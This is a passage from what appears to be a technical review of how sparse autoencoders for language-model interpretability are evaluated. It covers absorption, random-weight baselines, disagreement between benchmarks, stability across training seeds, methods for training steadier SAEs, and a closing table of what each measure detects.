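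No value of $L_0$ was best for every purpose. A low $L_0$ often made latents easier to interpret, while a high one improved reconstruction and reduced absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, an SAE might have one latent for words that start with S and another for "snake". Training for sparsity might keep the first latent off whenever the second is on, since this means one fewer active latent. Replacing "spider" with "snake" would then switch off the "starts with S" latent, although both words start with S.

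Absorption is one known cause of fragile latents, and researchers can measure it without an attack. Absorption generally got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while reconstruction and interpretability scores generally improved. Anyone choosing an SAE by the usual measures would probably pick a large dictionary, which may be more fragile. In Li and colleagues' synonym test, the larger SAE for each Gemma model kept slightly fewer of its original latents, which is consistent with larger dictionaries being more fragile.

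In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high scores require a model that has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. To score a latent, they highlighted tokens in a text and asked a language model which highlights matched the latent's description. In many settings, especially with larger models, the SAEs for random models scored close to those for trained models on both interpretability and reconstruction. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the interpretability scores fell almost to chance.

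Random models may do well because their activations still depend on which token they receive. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. A latent that responds only to "raised" is easy to describe and may even be an accurate account of a random model. But replacing "raised" with "increased" would switch it off, so preferring easily described latents could favour fragile ones.

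The other measures are still useful despite the scores of random models. The loss recovered makes sense only for a trained model, because a random one predicts badly with or without the SAE. Practical tasks can also distinguish trained models from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) compared SAEs for two trained image models with a baseline that used random weights. Reconstruction scores overlapped, ranging from 0.65 to 0.94 for the trained models and from 0.59 to 0.92 for the baseline. On a measure of how well the latents identified anatomy, where chance is 0.5, the best SAEs scored about 0.82 and 0.85, while the baseline scored at most 0.65.

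Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and made part of the SAE random. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting positions. In another, they could move as long as their cosine similarity with those positions stayed at 0.8 or above. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.79 for explained variance, compared with 0.90 and 0.85 for fully trained SAEs. The researchers conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs.

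That conclusion is somewhat too strong. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component, perpendicular to that starting point, that is 0.6 times its full length, so the second version is far from random. The rest of the SAE also learns as usual. The interpretability gap may be real too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the same test five times on one SAE for the same language model and layer, and estimated that a difference of 0.016 between two SAEs is reliable. The gap here is 0.03. The experiment still shows that an SAE can score almost as well with much less freedom to learn its dictionary.

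Artificial data provide a more direct test, because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE reconstructed the vectors about equally well, explaining about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE found 43% of the true features while the other three found only 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones.

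### Do the measures agree?

Existing measures don't all rank SAEs in the same order. If they did, a robustness score might add little. Chanin compared the rankings from the more informative SAEBench measures. For four very different SAEs, the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44. For 12 training runs of four similar designs, it was 0.08, so the measures ranked them almost independently.

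Some of this disagreement comes from faulty measures. Two SAEBench tests remove a few latents and check whether a classifier loses the intended concept and nothing else. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) does this to correct a biased classifier, and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) does it to separate related classes. In Chanin's experiments, when the tests removed 500 latents, scores on both fell over the course of training. On artificial data, a perfect SAE also scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on SCR at the test's standard setting. Chanin advises against using either test. Reconstruction error was much steadier than the other measures, which may be one reason researchers rely on it, but steadiness doesn't show that it measures the right thing.

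None of these comparisons includes robustness to changed inputs, and no published study appears to have measured it alongside reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability across a large set of SAEs. Li and colleagues tested several SAEs, but they used different pairs of texts for each, so their results can't be compared across SAEs. It is therefore still unclear whether SAEs that score well on the usual measures tend to be more or less robust.

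The SAEs from SAEBench would suit such a study, because many of them were trained on the same layer of the same model. Researchers would need to test each SAE on the same texts and edits. They would also have to compare SAEs with similar $L_0$, since an SAE with more active latents may have more that are close to the cutoff. Otherwise, a correlation between robustness and reconstruction might only reflect the number of active latents.

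Running time is an obstacle. SAEBench is designed to finish each test within one or two hours per SAE. Li and colleagues' longer attack took about 10 minutes, so only 6 to 12 attacks would fit. Paraphrases and synonyms would be much faster to test. They would not find the worst case, but they could show whether robustness to ordinary rewording correlates with the other measures.

### Stability across training seeds

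Some researchers call an SAE stable if training it again with a different random seed gives similar latents. This is separate from robustness to inputs, which concerns how the latents of one trained SAE differ between two inputs. If every training run found the two directions in the earlier example, seed stability would be perfect, but the latents would still swap after a tiny change to the activations.

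Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 activations with different seeds. They took one as a reference and estimated how often each of its latents reappeared in the other 95:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\big(w_i, w_j^{(s)}\big) \geq 0.7\right].$$

Here $w_i$ is the latent's dictionary direction and $w_j^{(s)}$ is a direction in SAE $s$. The average was about 0.75. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

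Researchers have measured how seed stability relates to the usual scores, but not how robustness to inputs does. The latents that reappeared across seeds had higher interpretability scores and accounted for most of the reconstruction. Removing them did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable latents. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned fragments of words 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

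Although the individual unstable latents changed direction between runs, together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they are not simply noise. For example, one SAE might describe points on a plane using a horizontal and a vertical direction, while another uses two diagonals. Both can describe every point, but their latents don't match. *SALVE* (2025) found a similar pattern when it trained ten autoencoders on an image classifier. The autoencoders learned different latents, but suppressing the main latent for a class affected the classifier's accuracy in nearly the same way each time, so a conclusion about the model can be more stable than the latents used to reach it.

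Estimates of seed stability vary widely. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. In the paper's own experiments on a small Pythia model, about 64% of latents were stable across three seeds when the SAE kept 64 active latents, 56% when it kept 128, and 3% when it kept 256. At 256, most latents were rarely or never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. The paper adds that Gerasimov and colleagues also found that more active latents reduced stability, although reconstruction improved.

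Lim and colleagues could predict from a single training run which latents were stable across seeds. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what they had expected. Seed stability and robustness to inputs may therefore conflict, because a small change in the activations can most easily replace one latent with another where directions are crowded. Neither their study nor Gerasimov's tests this. Lim and colleagues also found few near-duplicates, so directions only 10 degrees apart, as in the example, may be unusual.

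The two properties also differ in when latents count as the same. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so Gerasimov and colleagues' rule would match the two directions in the example, while the concept overlap ratio counts them as completely different. A fairer robustness score might give partial credit when an edit replaces a latent with one pointing in nearly the same direction. But if the two latents have different labels, someone reading the explanation will still see a different concept.

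Two training runs can learn the same dictionary but explain the same input differently. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for at least one dictionary, two encoders can reconstruct equally well but activate different latents on some inputs. In the two-direction example, the input (1, 0) is halfway between the two latents, so activating either one gives the same error. Nelson and colleagues therefore argue that comparisons of training runs should check both the dictionary and which latents are active on each input.

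### Training steadier SAEs

Several groups have tried to make SAEs more stable, but they define stability differently. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues want latents to depend less on which words occur together. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), they replace 30% of the tokens in each training text with "..." before running the language model, then train the SAE on the resulting activations. They do this to stop specific latents from absorbing general ones.

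The benefits were clearest for the sparsest SAEs, with an $L_0$ of 20. The score for avoiding absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on a Pythia model and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma2-2B. The score on a probing test, which trains simple classifiers on a few latents to detect known concepts, rose from 73.5% to 75.6% on Pythia but fell slightly on Gemma. On eight datasets that differed from the training data, classifiers based on the latents improved by 1.48% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma, but they still did worse than classifiers trained directly on the models' activations.

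Narayanaswamy and colleagues say that masking consistently improves every measure, but it made the result worse in 16 of the 40 comparisons in their main results. Of all 40 comparisons, 16 used SCR or TPP, the two tests that Chanin advises against. Some of the gains may also be noise. Chanin estimates that a difference between two SAEs is unreliable below 3.5 percentage points for probes that use a single latent, and below 1.2 points for probes that use five. The study did not search for edits that change the latents, so it doesn't show whether masking would resist an attack.

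*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits the effect of input changes more directly, by adding a penalty on the squared size of the latents. For a given activation vector $h$, the best latents minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|h - W_{dec}z\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|z\|_1 + \lambda_2\|z\|_2^2.$$

The first penalty, $\lambda_1\|z\|_1$, encourages sparsity. The second makes it cheaper to share activation between similar latents than to put it all on one. The paper's stability argument implies that

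$$\|z - z'\| \leq \frac{\|W_{dec}\|}{2\lambda_2}\,\|h - h'\|,$$

where $\|W_{dec}\|$ is the most that the decoder can stretch any vector.

In the two-direction example, setting both penalties to 0.1 gives latent values of about (0.414, 0.406) for (1, 0.01) and (0.406, 0.414) for (1, −0.01). Both latents stay active, and the ratio of the change in the latents to the change in the activations falls from about 70 to 0.57, well within the guaranteed limit of 7. But $L_0$ rises from 1 to 2, and the share of squared length reconstructed falls from 99.4% to 96.7%. The guarantee covers only the best possible latents, which an SAE's encoder may not find. It also applies only to changes in the activations, so a small edit to the text can still change the activations a lot.

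Other methods aim for stability across training runs. Nelson and colleagues let latents take negative values, so that an SAE does not need two latents for opposite directions, and encourage latents that are active together to be easier to tell apart. They report better stability and lower reconstruction error than a standard TopK SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues combine latents from several training runs, remove near-duplicates and keep those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE had almost the same explained variance as an ordinary one, so greater seed stability did not require much worse reconstruction in this case.

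Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) found in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* that attacks designed for an ordinary language model transferred less well to a model running on an SAE's reconstructions when the SAE was sparser. Their result measures the robustness of the model, not of the explanation.

### What each measure can detect

The table includes probing and absorption because both can reveal problems with latents that reconstruction and sparsity do not. An explanation that gives every text the same latents gets a perfect robustness score if researchers test only whether small edits change the latents. Searching for unrelated texts with the same latents, as Li and colleagues also did, would reveal this problem.

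| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Information missing from the reconstruction | Meaningless latents, and similar inputs with different latents |
| Loss recovered | Missing information that the model needs to predict the next token | The same problems, if the model's predictions stay accurate |
| $L_0$ | Explanations with too many active latents to read | Whether the active latents are the right ones |
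| Interpretability score | Latents that no short description can predict | Latents tied to single words, and unreliable weak activations |
| Probing | Known concepts that a few latents fail to capture | Concepts for which there are no labelled examples |
| Absorption | General latents that switch off when a specific one takes over | Other causes of fragility |
| Seed stability | Latents that depend on the training run | Latents of a finished SAE that change after a small edit |
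| Robustness to inputs | Latents that change after a small edit | Stable but wrong explanations, and whether a change was correct |
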